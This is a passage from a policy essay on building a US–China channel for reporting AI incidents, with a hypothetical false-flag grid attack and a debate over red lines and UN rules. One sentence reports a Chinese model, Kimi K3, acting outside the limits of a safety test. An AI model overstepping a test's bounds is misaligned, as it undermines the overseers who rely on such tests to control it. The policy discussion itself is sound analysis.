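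A US–China AI channel might work better if it connected technical staff who have standing permission to confirm facts and exchange data. The staff would also need to know which incidents were theirs to handle, because the two governments agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News, and messages about an attack on a power grid could plausibly go through either channel.

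The two governments should have little trouble finding routine messages to send. At the October event, Chan suggested starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. Besides the American cases, the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* mentions a Chinese one, in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 acted outside the limits of a safety test. Discussing such cases would let the staff practice and show each government what the other considers serious.

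### A false trail to Beijing

Suppose a criminal gang downloads a Chinese open-weight model, rents servers in several countries and breaks into an American power company. The gang has bet that the company's shares will fall, so it doesn't ask for a ransom and wants investigators to blame someone else. It leaves Chinese-language comments in its code, works during Beijing office hours and copies a technique associated with Chinese state hackers. Then it cuts off electricity to half a million people.

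Attackers have tried this kind of deception before. In February 2018, hackers disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea and planted false evidence pointing to North Korea. The security company Kaspersky showed a month later that part of the evidence was forged, and the United States eventually charged Russian military intelligence officers. The false trail would be more believable in the power company's case, because there is strong evidence that Chinese state hackers have entered American energy networks.

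Investigators would probably also discover which model the gang used, but they would learn very little from this, since anyone can download it. The public could easily confuse an attack that used a Chinese model with an attack by China. A headline about a Chinese AI attack on the power grid would be literally true but badly misleading, and Bessent has already spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, as AsiaOne reported.

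Bessent's description of the channel has a gap here. If each government reports incidents involving its own models, China would have to report this one. But Beijing wouldn't know about it, because the gang is running its own copy of the model. Washington needs to be able to ask about incidents as well as receive warnings. The 1971 agreement let either side request information about an unexplained incident.

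After a cyberattack on a power company, American officials might first send Beijing the time of the attack, the addresses of the servers involved and a few fragments of the code. They would ask whether any of the servers were in China and request that Beijing preserve those servers' records. They would leave out anything American intelligence agencies had learned by spying on China. They would also leave out how the attackers got in, since other power companies might have the same weakness.

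If a gang launched a cyberattack on the United States and one of the servers it used was in Shanghai, China could send the records of who rented the server. American investigators could check the records and trace the payment to the gang. Beijing would also ask its own hackers whether they were responsible, but the answer would be of less use to Washington, because a guilty government would deny the attack too.

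Some illustrative numbers show the difference. Suppose Washington initially thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the Chinese government was responsible. A denial is certain either way, so the figure stays at 60 percent. Now suppose China would produce checkable records that point to a gang half the time if it is innocent, but only 5 percent of the time if it is guilty, because good forgeries are difficult. If the records arrive, the chance that China is guilty becomes

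(0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.13,

or about 13 percent. If no records arrive, it rises to about 74 percent. An innocent Beijing therefore has a strong reason to answer in detail, even if it dislikes sharing police records with Americans.

Washington could then hold off on sanctions or a counterattack while police in both countries looked for the gang. If China sent nothing, it would at least have had a chance to explain. But a guilty government could use the channel to gain time or learn what investigators knew. Washington could limit this risk by setting a deadline and withholding some evidence to check the answers against.

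The channel would be less useful if the attacker were North Korea. Beijing would still want to clear itself, but might not want to hand over evidence against an ally. It could show that the customer who rented a server had no connection with the Chinese government, but not help identify him. Even this partial answer might prevent retaliation against the wrong country, so the channel can be useful against rogue states even if the two countries have not agreed to deny them AI.

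### Exchanges, red lines or UN rules

Experts disagree about how formal the cooperation should be. The least formal option is an exchange without negotiation, which MacCarthy and Schonander favor in their July article for Brookings. They call this approach "parallel", a word borrowed from Sheehan, and give the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a model. Both governments already wanted to keep humans in control of those weapons, so Biden and Xi had to negotiate only the announcement. The two countries might agree on red lines later, once their experts have built some trust.

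Paul Triolo thinks the two governments could create a way to manage crises and set red lines on AI-assisted hacking, biological dangers, military escalation by autonomous systems, theft of models and use of AI by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander consider this too much to expect from the next phase of the talks. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, also rejected arms control as a framework for now, China Daily reported. He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations, and he preferred standards and guidelines.

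The supplier model helps identify which measures need an agreement. To stop terrorists from getting a biological weapon, each government mainly needs to know what the other is doing, which it can learn through parallel exchanges. A limit on publishing the weights of the strongest models needs agreed terms and a way to check compliance, not just exchanges, because either country's companies could gain by cheating. Exchanges also wouldn't help against a third party that threatens only one of the two countries.

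MacCarthy and Schonander cite the example of American and Soviet experts, who worked together on satellite monitoring, inspections and missile data. Much of that work supported arms control treaties, which gave the experts commitments to verify.

Even if the rest of the dialogue is modest, the two governments need to negotiate the terms of the incident channel. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the two sides might promise to contact each other about urgent developments. But each could decide for itself what was urgent, and a government that had heard nothing would not know whether the other was hiding an incident or had judged it unimportant. The governments could agree on a threshold for reporting, a list of contacts and a time limit for the first reply without restricting either country's AI. Triolo's red lines cover much more, and two of them, on autonomous systems and theft of models,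 concern what the governments do to each other. Those two could delay agreement on keeping AI from terrorists.

Zheng wants understandings between Washington and Beijing to grow into wider rules through the United Nations, which already has a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance. Zheng wants these bodies to address non-state actors and clarify what each government must do to stop misuse from its territory. Resolution 1540, which requires countries to pass laws without naming particular groups, is an obvious model. A similar rule for AI would cover developers in France and other countries outside a US–China agreement.

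The main obstacle to global AI rules is American policy. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). UN negotiations are also slow, while open models catch up with closed ones in months. Washington and Beijing could define an incident much sooner and offer the definition to other governments later. Shared biological safeguards might spread the same way, since a developer in a third country could adopt a published standard without waiting for a treaty.
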